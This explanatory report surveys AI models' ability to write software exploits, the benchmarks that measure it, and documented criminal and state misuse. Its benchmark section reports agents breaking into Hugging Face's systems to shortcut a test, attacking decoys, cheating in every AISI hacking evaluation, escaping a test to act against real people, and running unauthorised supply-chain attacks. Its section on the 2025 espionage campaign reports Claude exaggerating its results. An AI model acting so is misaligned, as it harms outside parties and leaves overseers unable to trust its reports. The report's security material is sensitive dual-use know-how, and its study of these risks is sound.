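In April, Carlini and colleagues made a first attempt to test whether Mythos Preview could turn known flaws into working exploits. They gave it a list of 100 Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025, and it picked 40 that looked exploitable. It wrote working exploits for more than half of those 40. But the flaws were old enough that the model could have read about them in training, and in a few cases it referred to exploitation guides that others had published.

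The June study by Xiao and colleagues was more careful. One half covered 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. Each model received the change to the code, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The researchers withheld the original bug report and Mozilla's test for the flaw, and the models had no internet access. A proof of concept counted only if it crashed the old version but not the new one. An exploit had to read a random secret from a file the engine should never be able to reach, again only on the old version.

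The other half covered 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Each flaw let someone with an ordinary account take over the whole machine. Microsoft does not publish the source code, so the models had to work from compiled programs and rough reconstructions. They received only what an attacker could get on the day of the patch. All 21 flaws dated from after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised an answer.

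| | Firefox's JavaScript engine | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Proofs of concept, Mythos Preview | 14 | 18 |
| Working exploits, Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Proofs of concept, Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 15 |
| Working exploits, Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview's first proof of concept | about 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| All of Mythos Preview's proofs of concept | about 3 hours | within 6 hours |

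Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released to the public, was not far behind at triggering flaws, but the two models differed much more in writing exploits. Comparing them only on crashes would have badly underestimated the difference in what an attacker could do with them.

Costs jump similarly. The 18 Windows proofs of concept cost roughly $2,200 in model usage fees, or about $120 each. The eight exploits cost $15,700, or $1,962.50 each, about sixteen times as much per exploit as per proof of concept. These figures exclude the salaries of the people who built the harness. In March, Opus 4.6's two crude Firefox exploits had also cost about $2,000 each. Three months later, the same amount paid for an exploit that gave complete control of a Windows machine. OpenAI's Linux run in November cost even less per flaw on average, although it also had to find the flaws. Linux's public source code makes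 the work easier.

Microsoft rates how likely each flaw is to be exploited, and customers can use these ratings to decide what to fix first. It had rated 14 of the 21 flaws "less likely" or "unlikely", and Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 13 of those 14. Most of these only cause a crash, so they are little evidence that Microsoft misjudged the likelihood of exploitation. But the model also wrote a full exploit for a flaw rated "unlikely", which is evidence against that rating. Xiao and colleagues suggest that Microsoft based its ratings on what human researchers could do.

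### Hours against days

Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour, and all eight in about 12 hours. These times are based on the fastest of three attempts at each flaw, so an attacker would have to run many attempts in parallel to match them.

Half of the Firefox fixes in the study were visible in Mozilla's public code for at least 19 days before they were included in a release. Users could not install a fix until that release. An attacker who started work when one of these fixes appeared could have built an exploit the same day and had more than two weeks to use it.

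Microsoft publishes its fixes and its updates together, so the delay for Windows comes after release. Xiao and colleagues use the schedule of Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations and is probably faster than most. Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of an organisation's devices, and it forces a restart on day 11. The researchers estimate that Mythos Preview would have completed all eight exploits before any of those devices received the update.

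Such schedules used to be safer. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 N-days took attackers a month or more to exploit. The public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a serious 2023 flaw in networking equipment, took about two weeks. An 11-day rollout would have finished before those exploits appeared, but it is far too slow when an exploit takes a day. Some equipment takes much longer to update. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the firmware fix could take months to reach the machines that need it.

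Xiao and colleagues' results don't quite support their stronger claim that a lone operator without specialised expertise can now turn a month of patches into exploits "in a single afternoon". Mythos Preview exploited 16 of the 39 flaws, or 41%, and the Firefox exploits took half a day even with the attempts running in parallel. Security specialists had also built the harness and the automatic checks used to distinguish real exploits from false ones. An amateur with the same model might do nearly as well, but the researchers didn't test this.

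The Firefox exploits also worked only on a stand-alone copy of the JavaScript engine. In an attack on a real user, the attacker's code would still have been inside the sandbox. The security firm Calif illustrates how much such defences matter with Ladybird, a young browser that has few of them. Claude produced a working exploit for Ladybird within hours, but any one of three defences in Safari would have stopped the same exploit. Calif contrasts those hours with the months that a specialist team might need for a well-defended browser.

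The Windows exploits are more realistic in this respect because they ran against a complete operating system. But they work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine, so an attacker would first need to get that access another way.

In both halves of the study, the researchers told the model where the flaw was, which is fair for N-days. The study left out finding a vulnerable victim, delivering the exploit and avoiding security software, all of which Xiao and colleagues say take time and money. They argue that a shortage of experts had held back exploit writing more than any other step. If so, making it cheap matters a good deal even though the other steps remain.

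### Whole browsers, phones and servers

Researchers outside Anthropic had begun to attack real browsers by the spring. VPNCentral's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain* describes how Mohan Pedhapati of the security company Hacktron built an exploit with Claude's help. It targeted an outdated copy of Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, bundled with the chat program Discord. The work took about a week, $2,283 and roughly 20 hours of human guidance. Three months later, Pedhapati reported in *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* that an OpenAI model had exploited the page-handling part of a recent version of Chrome with only "limited nudges".

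In August the security firm XBOW broke through all of Chrome's layers of protection. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) reports that the firm combined three previously unknown flaws to run code on a Windows computer as soon as the user loaded a web page. XBOW's agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. Google confirmed and fixed all three flaws and paid $250,000, its highest reward for a Chrome exploit. This is unusually good evidence because Google could check the exploit and had a financial reason to reject it if it didn't work.

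XBOW built the winning exploit in six days for about $40,000 in AI fees. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, the researcher who directed the agents, estimates that a team of four would previously have needed six to nine months. But the six days followed months of preparation, and the firm's first complete Chrome exploit had taken two months. The agents searched the code, tested ideas and wrote first drafts. People chose the targets, challenged the agents' results and decided which pieces to combine. A practised expert with a public model can evidently work many times faster than before, but this case doesn't show how a beginner would do.

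On 27 October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) presented five exploits by an unreleased research model. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026) lists what each exploit achieved and reports a search for public records of the fixes.

| Target | Result in the laboratory | Patch status |
|---|---|---|
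| Chrome | Ran code on the computer, outside the sandbox, after one visit to a web page | Google released the fix on 20 October |
| Safari | Let a website read data from other sites where the user was signed in | Apple released the fix on 29 June |
| Android | Copied photos and other data from a locked phone in the attacker's hands | Google has fixed it, according to Anthropic, but The Hacker News found no public record |
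| Windows | Crashed a server over the network and could keep it down | Microsoft released the fix in April |
| Linux | Took full control of a server over the network without a login | A fix came out on 15 October |

According to *Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms* (Ticong, 2026), the phone was a Pixel 9. The five results vary widely in severity. Crashing a server is a nuisance and can become expensive. The Linux exploit gives an attacker access to everything on the machine, but only if the server uses a particular networking feature. Anthropic published a week after Google released the Chrome fix, but some users may not have had it yet because Chrome updates take effect only when the user restarts the browser.

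The Firefox tests in the spring had supplied the flaws and used a browser component without a sandbox. The new model found its own flaws and broke out of a complete copy of Chrome. On Linux, it succeeded at the kind of remote attack that Mythos Preview had failed at in April.

Some of the October results were not entirely new. Carlini and colleagues had already said in April that Mythos Preview could exploit every major browser, and they described a web page that let an attacker write to the core of a visitor's operating system. They also listed a phone lock-screen bypass among their unpublished results. Most of the flaws had no fix yet, so the researchers published only cryptographic fingerprints of their files, which would let them prove later that they already had the files. They had also helped the model extend its browser exploits into more serious ones.

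By October, outsiders could check more of the story. Google's release notes credit an Anthropic researcher "assisted by Claude" for specific Chrome fixes, and Apple also credits Anthropic and Claude. Anthropic says it reported 62 critical or high-severity Chrome flaws that Google has since fixed, 13 of which allowed an escape from the sandbox. These records don't show how much of the work the model did by itself. Anthropic says there was "little human involvement", but The Hacker News points out that the company gives no step-by-step account of what people did. XBOW was more open about how its people and the model divided the work, and its people did a good deal of it.

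Neither company used its exploits on a real victim. American companies' models are no longer the only ones that can write exploits. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, the downloadable Chinese model from Echo's test, can also build complete exploits on its own. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's maker, but the finding is not favorable to Anthropic either, because its lead over a free model had lasted about five months.

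## Tests of hacking ability and what their scores mean

A five-month lead is a difference in test results. These tests measure *capability*, meaning how often a model succeeds at specified tasks when given a specified amount of help, time and money.

Risk depends on a model's capability, but also on things outside the model. Thieves are more likely to succeed in using a model to steal a hospital's records if they can easily get hold of the model, if the hospital is slow to install updates, if nobody watches its network, or if they already have a stolen password. A mediocre model that anyone can download might do more harm than an excellent one that only a few companies can use.

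### Four kinds of test

Many of the tests are based on *capture the flag*, a game that human hackers play in competitions. The organisers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately flawed system, and players who break in submit it as proof. Other tests use flaws found in real software, or a whole simulated network.

| Kind of test | What the model starts with | What counts as success | Example |
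|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag puzzle | A small system with a planted weakness | Submitting the hidden text | InterCode-CTF |
| Reproducing a known flaw | Real code and a description of the flaw | An input that triggers the flaw | CyberGym |
| Exploit task | Real code and a known flaw | A forbidden effect, such as running the attacker's code | ExploitBench |
| Cyber range | Access to a simulated network | Completing a long chain of steps | The Last Ones |

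Puzzles are easy to run and mark, but each one tests a skill in isolation. A range tests whether a model can keep an attack going for dozens of steps. Ranges take far more work to build, and the UK government's testers had only two in the spring of 2026.

### The 87% of 2024

In a small study in April 2024, Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested whether AI models could exploit 15 publicly known vulnerabilities in websites, Python packages and other open-source software. They gave an agent running GPT-4 the published CVE description of each flaw, a command line and a web browser. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15, or 87%, the figure that first made many people take AI hacking seriously. The other models they tried and two ordinary vulnerability scanners exploited none.

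The 87% is the share of flaws that GPT-4 exploited in at least one of five attempts. Single attempts succeeded 40% of the time. When the researchers removed the CVE descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 flaws, so it was much better at exploiting published flaws than at finding flaws itself.

The security researcher Chris Rohlf objected that exploits for many of these flaws were already online, where an agent with a web browser could find them. Fang and colleagues had not published their prompts, so outsiders couldn't easily check whether it had. The sample was also so small that one more success or failure would have moved the score by almost seven percentage points.

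Later models no longer need a description of the flaw, as the searches of OpenBSD and Firefox showed. Later tests are also much larger. CyberGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. The best agents reproduced under 20% of them when the benchmark came out in 2025, and over 85% in 2026. However, CyberGym still gives the model a description of each flaw and awards full marks for a proof of concept, so a model can score high on it and still score low on writing exploits.

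ExploitBench measures exploit writing directly, using 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome. For each flaw, it counts how many of 16 abilities the model shows across five attempts. The score is the average over all the flaws:

score = (1 / 41) × Σ (*c*ᵢ / 16)

Here *c*ᵢ is the number of abilities the model showed on flaw *i*, counted as 16 if the model ran code of its choice even once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model released in September, reports a score of 100% for Astra, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. A perfect score means that for every flaw, at least one attempt in five succeeded, so individual attempts may still fail. It also leaves no room to measure a better model. OpenAI had already retired two of its older hacking tests for the same reason.

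### An attack on an empty office

Before April 2025, no model could solve the expert-level puzzles from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). A year later, Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

AISI's first range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not finish the other range, Cooling Tower, which is built around industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is little evidence of how well it would attack the machinery.

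The results improved within weeks. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. With so few attempts, a gap at least as wide as the one between the earlier Mythos Preview's three completions of The Last Ones and the later version's six would turn up more than a third of the time even if the two versions were equally good. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that the later version had improved.

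The test networks had no security staff and little of the software that companies use to detect intruders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after being given access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

Results from Irregular, published by OpenAI, suggest that the lack of defenders in these tests matters. On a set of short challenges, Astra succeeded every time at finding and exploiting flaws and at simulated network attacks, but only 52% of the time at avoiding detection. In a monitored company, being detected may stop an intruder before the attack is complete.

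AISI has also compared models that anyone can download with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. It found that two downloadable Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautioned that this finding couldn't be used to predict whether downloadable models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. In July 2026 AISI and its US counterpart tested another such model, Kimi K3, and found that it was behind the leading American closed models.

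### Fifty models, then eight

The security company Forescout tested 50 models in 2025, including some sold on criminal forums. It reported that 55% failed at basic vulnerability research and 93% at writing exploits. A year later, every model it tested found the flaws, and half wrote a working exploit.

These percentages overstate the change. For the second round, Forescout chose only eight models, all of them either updated versions of the previous year's best performers or models that had done well on other tests, so weak models were left out from the start. Forescout also changed the method. In 2025 a researcher entered the model's suggested commands by hand, while in 2026 agents ran the commands themselves. The models did improve, though. The newer DeepSeek and Qwen models passed both research tasks, which their 2025 predecessors had failed.

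The four tasks were short code samples and two levels of a hacking game. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and the downloadable Kimi K2.5 completed all of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex refused to write exploits, which the results table records as a failure. A refusal is evidence of how the product will respond to users, but it gives almost no information about what the model could do if someone got around the refusal.

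Forescout then gave the same eight models a real program, OpenNDS, which runs the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks. Each model had five tries at finding a flaw that would let an attacker run code remotely. Opus 4.6 succeeded in three, and once found a flaw that Forescout's researchers had missed. In all five tries, Kimi K2.5, which had a perfect record on the exercises, reported flaws that did not exist or that nobody could exploit. DeepSeek v3.2 had failed the easier of the two exploit exercises but found a real flaw once. DeepSeek's one success could be luck, but Kimi's results are a reason not to rely on exercises to predict how a model will do on real software.

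### Right answers by the wrong route

A correct flag proves that the model obtained the flag, but not how. The model might have broken into the system, reproduced a published solution from its training data, or found the flag in a file that anyone could read.

Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, examined the records of 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges from four public benchmarks. For each correct flag, they checked whether the agent had really attacked the target and whether the flag appeared only after that attack. Both were true of 62% to 87% of the flags, depending on the benchmark. Two language models did most of the labelling. Security researchers who judged a sample without seeing the labels agreed with 93.5% of the labels for genuine solutions and 86.7% of those for doubtful ones.

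Some of the remaining flags were obtained without cheating. In 127 cases the flag appeared only in the agent's reasoning. Human reviewers decided that the agent had worked out 115 of these and recalled nine from its training. When a puzzle leaves its flag exposed, the fault is in the puzzle rather than the model, but the score is still misleading.

Counting only flags backed by an attack lowered every model's score by 17.4% to 22.6% and changed the models' order. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60, where 1 means an identical order, and on one benchmark it was close to zero. With only six models, a few swaps are enough to produce such a result, but many published comparisons between models rely on differences no larger.

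Leaked solutions are hard to exclude because many challenges and flaws are public. Milner and colleagues cite an earlier study, CTFusion, in which agents scored 14.4% on a reused set of challenges but 6.3% in live competitions, though the live challenges may simply have been harder. In the same study, web search raised one agent's score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of its flags came from published solutions.

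OpenAI found that when Astra failed to exploit a flaw it was given in ExploitBench, it broke in using a different V8 flaw it recalled from training. OpenAI warned that Astra's perfect score might be inflated, and built a second version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra still took control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so memory can't explain most of its ability. During the test it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

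While working on ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploit tasks, OpenAI's agents took a shortcut outside the test by breaking into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model were involved. OpenAI then built a simulation that placed decoy targets around the hardest tasks, to test whether a model would attack them instead of doing the tasks. It reports that Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra never did.

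On 28 September AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which corrupt software the target relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. By July, AISI had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Later, agents also escaped from an AISI test and took action against real people and organisations. The test was comparing an old range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs.

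When a model breaks out of a test to get the answer, a tester who counts the run as a success has measured the wrong thing. Marking it as a failure is not quite right either, since the model has shown considerable hacking ability.

### What the budget decides

A model's score depends partly on when testers stop each attempt. Milner and colleagues ended each attempt once it had cost $3. AISI sets its limits in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Its range tests allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit.

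For comparisons over time, AISI uses a much lower cap of 2.5 million tokens. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the longest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this *time horizon* was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. The revision raised the implied yearly growth from a little under threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

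It is unclear how far they beat them. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI had expert timings for little more than a third of the whole set and relied on estimates for the rest. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The cap makes the models comparable by lowering their success rates, so the results understate what all of them can do.

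Budgets also limit which models researchers test. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten machines from a hacking practice site, giving partial credit for each stage of an attack. The best model completed 35% of the stages on average, and the paper concluded that current agents "remain limited". But the study excluded any model that cost more than $10 per million output tokens. Opus 4.6 cost up to $25, according to Forescout. The 35% therefore shows what cheap models could do and doesn't contradict AISI's 73%, which came from a model that most people could not access.

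The number of attempts matters as much as the money. If a model succeeds with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If attempts were independent, Mythos Preview's three completions in ten would give it a 66% chance of finishing The Last Ones at least once in three tries, but real attempts often aren't independent. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 30 web challenges that had no public solutions. A single agent using GPT-5 tried each challenge three times and succeeded in 45 of the 90 runs. If every run had had an independent 50% chance of success, the agent would have solved about 26 challenges at least once. It solved 19, including 12 that it solved every time. Repeating an attempt helps mainly with tasks that are just within a model's ability.

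Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, also solved 19 using Opus 4.5, and so did two more elaborate arrangements of GPT-5 agents. The older GPT-4.1 solved nine. The stronger systems mostly failed on the same kinds of challenge, including flaws in a site's business rules (the web version of logic bugs), flaws that appear only when two requests arrive at almost the same moment, and database attacks in which the page shows no direct result.

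Bouchari and colleagues argue that these results fall well short of the near-human success reported earlier. Removing public solutions may explain part of the difference. They also stopped each run after 50 steps and used models from 2025, so their result is better evidence about which flaws are hard than about how well the strongest models perform now.

### When a model is "Critical"

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking capability, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. The framework is the company's internal policy on which precautions a dangerous ability requires. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

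- It can find unknown flaws of every severity and write working exploits for them in many well-protected, real and critical systems, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, when told only the goal.

The decision came in two stages. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level. It then ran more tests. In the most important one, which had no score, its experts gave Astra a browser, an operating system, the source code for both and some standard tools, and told it to break in. The experts could supervise the model for safety and check its results, but they were not allowed to give it ideas or steer its research.

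Astra broke out of the browser's sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the defences in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the public release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and gained full control from an ordinary account within 12 hours.

In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that involved real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included finding previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

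This evidence may not meet the first condition as written. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems, and the framework's definition gives no number. OpenAI's two sets of results also seem to differ on whether Astra can beat the best defences, perhaps because the testers meant different things by "hardened".

There is still a good case for the decision. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound, because more time or a better harness might bring out abilities that the tests missed. A model that can break into two well-defended products in a couple of days can probably break into others. Wrongly clearing a model could also put a powerful weapon in public hands, which is much worse than the loss of some time and customers if OpenAI wrongly calls one Critical.

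Unlike a score, which places a model on a scale without requiring any particular action, a threshold requires a yes-or-no judgement that commits the company to doing something. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, encrypted copies of the model, added monitoring that could stop its work, and limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI also wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the judgement.

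## Documented use by criminals, states and novices

*Malicious use* of a model means using it to help break into, damage or steal from a computer system without the owner's consent, whether or not the attempt succeeds. AI companies, security firms and police forces now report such cases every few months. Few people doubt that attackers use the models, but there is disagreement about how much difference the models make.

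That difference is usually called *uplift*, meaning how much more a person can do with a model than with the tools they already had. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes it as the extra harm an attacker causes with AI, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Investigators can often see what an attacker did with a model, but can only estimate what the same attacker would have done without one.

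### Four claims about one attack

Suppose a dental clinic's receptionist gives away a password in reply to a fake email written by a chatbot, and a gang uses the password to steal patient records. A journalist might make any of four claims about this theft, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker used a model | Chat logs, or traces of a model in the attacker's files | The model's provider, or the people investigating the break-in |
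| The model did most of the work | A record of what the model did and what people did | The provider has the model's share, and the attackers know the rest |
| The attack succeeded because of the model | Proof that the model's contribution got the attackers in, and that their own efforts would have failed | Mainly the victim and its investigators |
| The attack would not have happened otherwise | Knowledge of what the attackers could and would have done without a model | Nobody directly, though the attackers' past record and experiments can help |

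The gang used a model, but people did most of the work, including choosing the clinic, sending the email and copying the records. The theft may still have succeeded because of the model, if the receptionist would have ignored the gang's own badly written emails. But it would probably have happened anyway, because a gang that can't write a convincing email can buy a stolen password. Conversely, a model might do nearly all the work in an attack that an ordinary scanning tool could have carried out just as well.

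### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In September 2025 the company detected a group, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful break-ins, which SC Media puts at three to five organisations, or roughly 10–17% of the targets.

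The evidence that the attackers used a model is strong because Anthropic had the records of its own product. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, basing this partly on the pace, which peaked at several operations per second. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing an exploit, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. People also approved the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take.

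That percentage seems to leave out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built the framework around Claude and that this was the hardest part. The model therefore did most of the work after someone entered a target, but its share of the whole project is unknown.

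It is harder to say whether the break-ins succeeded because of Claude. The group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools, which Claude operated. Claude also exaggerated its results, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as discoveries. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* suggests that these false reports may explain why so few of the attacks succeeded. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had sped up and which could have been done with ordinary tools.

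Klein estimated that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people. This is a large saving in labor, but a state can find ten hackers, so the estimate is weak evidence that the campaign would not have happened without a model.

Critics also objected to how little Anthropic published. The report contained no *indicators of compromise*, the technical traces, such as network addresses, that let organisations check whether the same attackers have broken into their systems. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont said the report therefore gave defenders nothing to act on, and that existing products could already detect the attackers' techniques. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported that several other independent experts had doubts about Anthropic's account.

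The lack of detail matters most for the claim about China. SC Media noted that Anthropic had not published its method of attribution and that no government agency had publicly confirmed the conclusion. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that it worked office hours and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. The missing indicators give less reason to doubt that Claude was involved, because Anthropic had to admit that its safeguards had failed when it reported the case, even though an AI company may benefit from a story in which its product does the work of ten hackers.

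### A zero-day written in textbook style

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that the group believed an attacker had developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it in a mass attack on a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web page. The exploit bypassed *two-factor authentication*, the second check that many sites require after a password, but the attackers would still have needed a valid username and password for each target. Google warned the tool's maker and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

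Google had no chat logs, so it bases its "high confidence" that the criminals used an AI model on their code. The code was neatly laid out in textbook style, was full of explanatory comments, and included a made-up CVSS severity score, which would be strange for a criminal to add by hand. Google does not believe the model was its own, Gemini.

This is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a chatbot to write the code. Google points out that the flaw was a logic bug, caused by a programmer's mistaken assumption about what to trust, and that language models spot such mistakes better than fuzzers do. But people find logic bugs too. Google reported no victims, so there may have been no successful attack to credit to AI.

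### Agents in the autumn of 2026

By September, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, was telling people to assume that every group of attackers uses AI in some way, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. If Hultquist is right, we learn very little about a particular attack from knowing that the attacker used a model. The newer reports give more information about how much of the work the models do.

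*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a server that an attacker had left exposed to the internet. The server held a multi-agent system, connected to several language models, that examined patches for popular web applications, wrote exploits for the flaws the patches fixed, and ran those exploits. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both writing and running exploits "without a human in the loop". The system did to real websites roughly what Xiao and colleagues had tested in the laboratory. Investigators could examine the attacker's own files, which are better evidence of how the work was divided than one provider's logs.

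The server also held data stolen from victims, but it isn't clear whether the agents stole it. The operator had tools for guessing passwords as well, and a note in the settings described the exploit system as a "pilot".

Anthropic's September report covers attacks between December 2025 and August 2026, and it includes indicators of compromise for several of the groups. Three cases differ in how much the attackers left to the model:

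- A Russian espionage group used Claude throughout its operations, but a person made each decision about whom to target. It stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.
- Criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion group broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Agents did nearly all of the work.
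- A French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and got into at least 14. The activist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, which worked on at least four sites.

The activist's campaign is probably the best public evidence for an attack that would not have happened without AI. The activist ran many break-ins at once while also building a search engine for stolen personal data, which one person would struggle to do without AI. But lone hackers broke into many organisations before AI, and Claude's logs aren't enough to tell how skilled this one already was.

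Anthropic says none of these operations relied on an entirely new technique. Attackers still used stolen passwords and fake emails, and exploited unpatched machines. The hacking cases also did not involve the Mythos models that performed well in exploit tests. Anthropic also warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

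The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert from 13 November, describes ARTEX, a free harness that its developer said was for authorised security testing. Attackers had used it since at least August. In one campaign against South Korean financial institutions, they stole the personal information of about 67,000 people. Some intruders gained privileged access in under three hours. Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (2026) reports that ARTEX can run on almost any language model and that copies continued to circulate after the developer withdrew it.

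The evidence for the four claims varies a good deal between these cases:

| Case | Used a model | Model did most of the work | Succeeded because of the model | Would not have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Strong | Good for the attacks, poor for the preparation | Mixed | Weak |
| Criminal zero-day | Good | Unknown | No known victims | No known victims |
| Exposed server with agents | Strong | Good | Unclear | Unknown |
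| French-speaking activist | Strong | Fair | Good for at least four sites | Fair |
| South Korean thefts using ARTEX | Good | Fair, judging by the tool's design | Unclear | Weak |

### A reporter and two free models

The FBI says that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks, and Anthropic similarly argues in its September report that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. However, some known attackers are poor examples of novices. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group as undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company.

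*I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) offers stronger evidence that models help novices. Greg Otto, a CyberScoop reporter with no coding experience, spent six hours searching with two free AI models and found a flaw in WPIDE, a WordPress add-on that more than 40,000 sites use. The flaw could let an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making unwanted changes. An outside security company confirmed the flaw within 24 hours, and it received a CVE.

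Google's Gemini suggested what kind of software to examine. Otto then followed a model's step-by-step instructions on what to install and which parts of the code to look at. The model also explained concepts that were new to Otto.

As a security reporter, Otto also knew things that most beginners don't, including that hardly anyone cares about flaws in abandoned software, that thousands of experts already examine Linux, that criminals have exploited file-handling tools before, and where to report the flaw. This knowledge may have saved many hours, though none of it involved writing code.

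The experiment shows that a person who can't program can use free models to find a real flaw in widely used software. It gives almost no information about how many such people would succeed. A single success is possible even if only 5% of novices could do it, and a reporter who finds a flaw is much more likely to publish an article than one who spends six hours and finds nothing.

No one measured what Otto could have done without a model. A proper test would have a large group of beginners look for flaws, with a randomly chosen half given models and the rest using search engines and ordinary scanning tools. Otto also only had to find and demonstrate a flaw, and attacking a real victim requires much more.

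Otto concludes that for many kinds of flaw, the barrier to discovery "has disappeared". One success can't establish that, but it does show that someone who isn't a trained researcher can find a flaw with these models.

### What threat reports miss and what they exaggerate

Many attacks that use AI probably never appear in public reports. Investigators who recover an exploit often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it, and attackers can run downloadable models on computers that no AI company monitors. ITPro reports that one group linked to China hosted its own model on hijacked cloud computers during a campaign against US medical facilities. The FBI says Chinese models, especially the cheap DeepSeek Flash family, were the most common on the attackers' copies of ARTEX that researchers examined.

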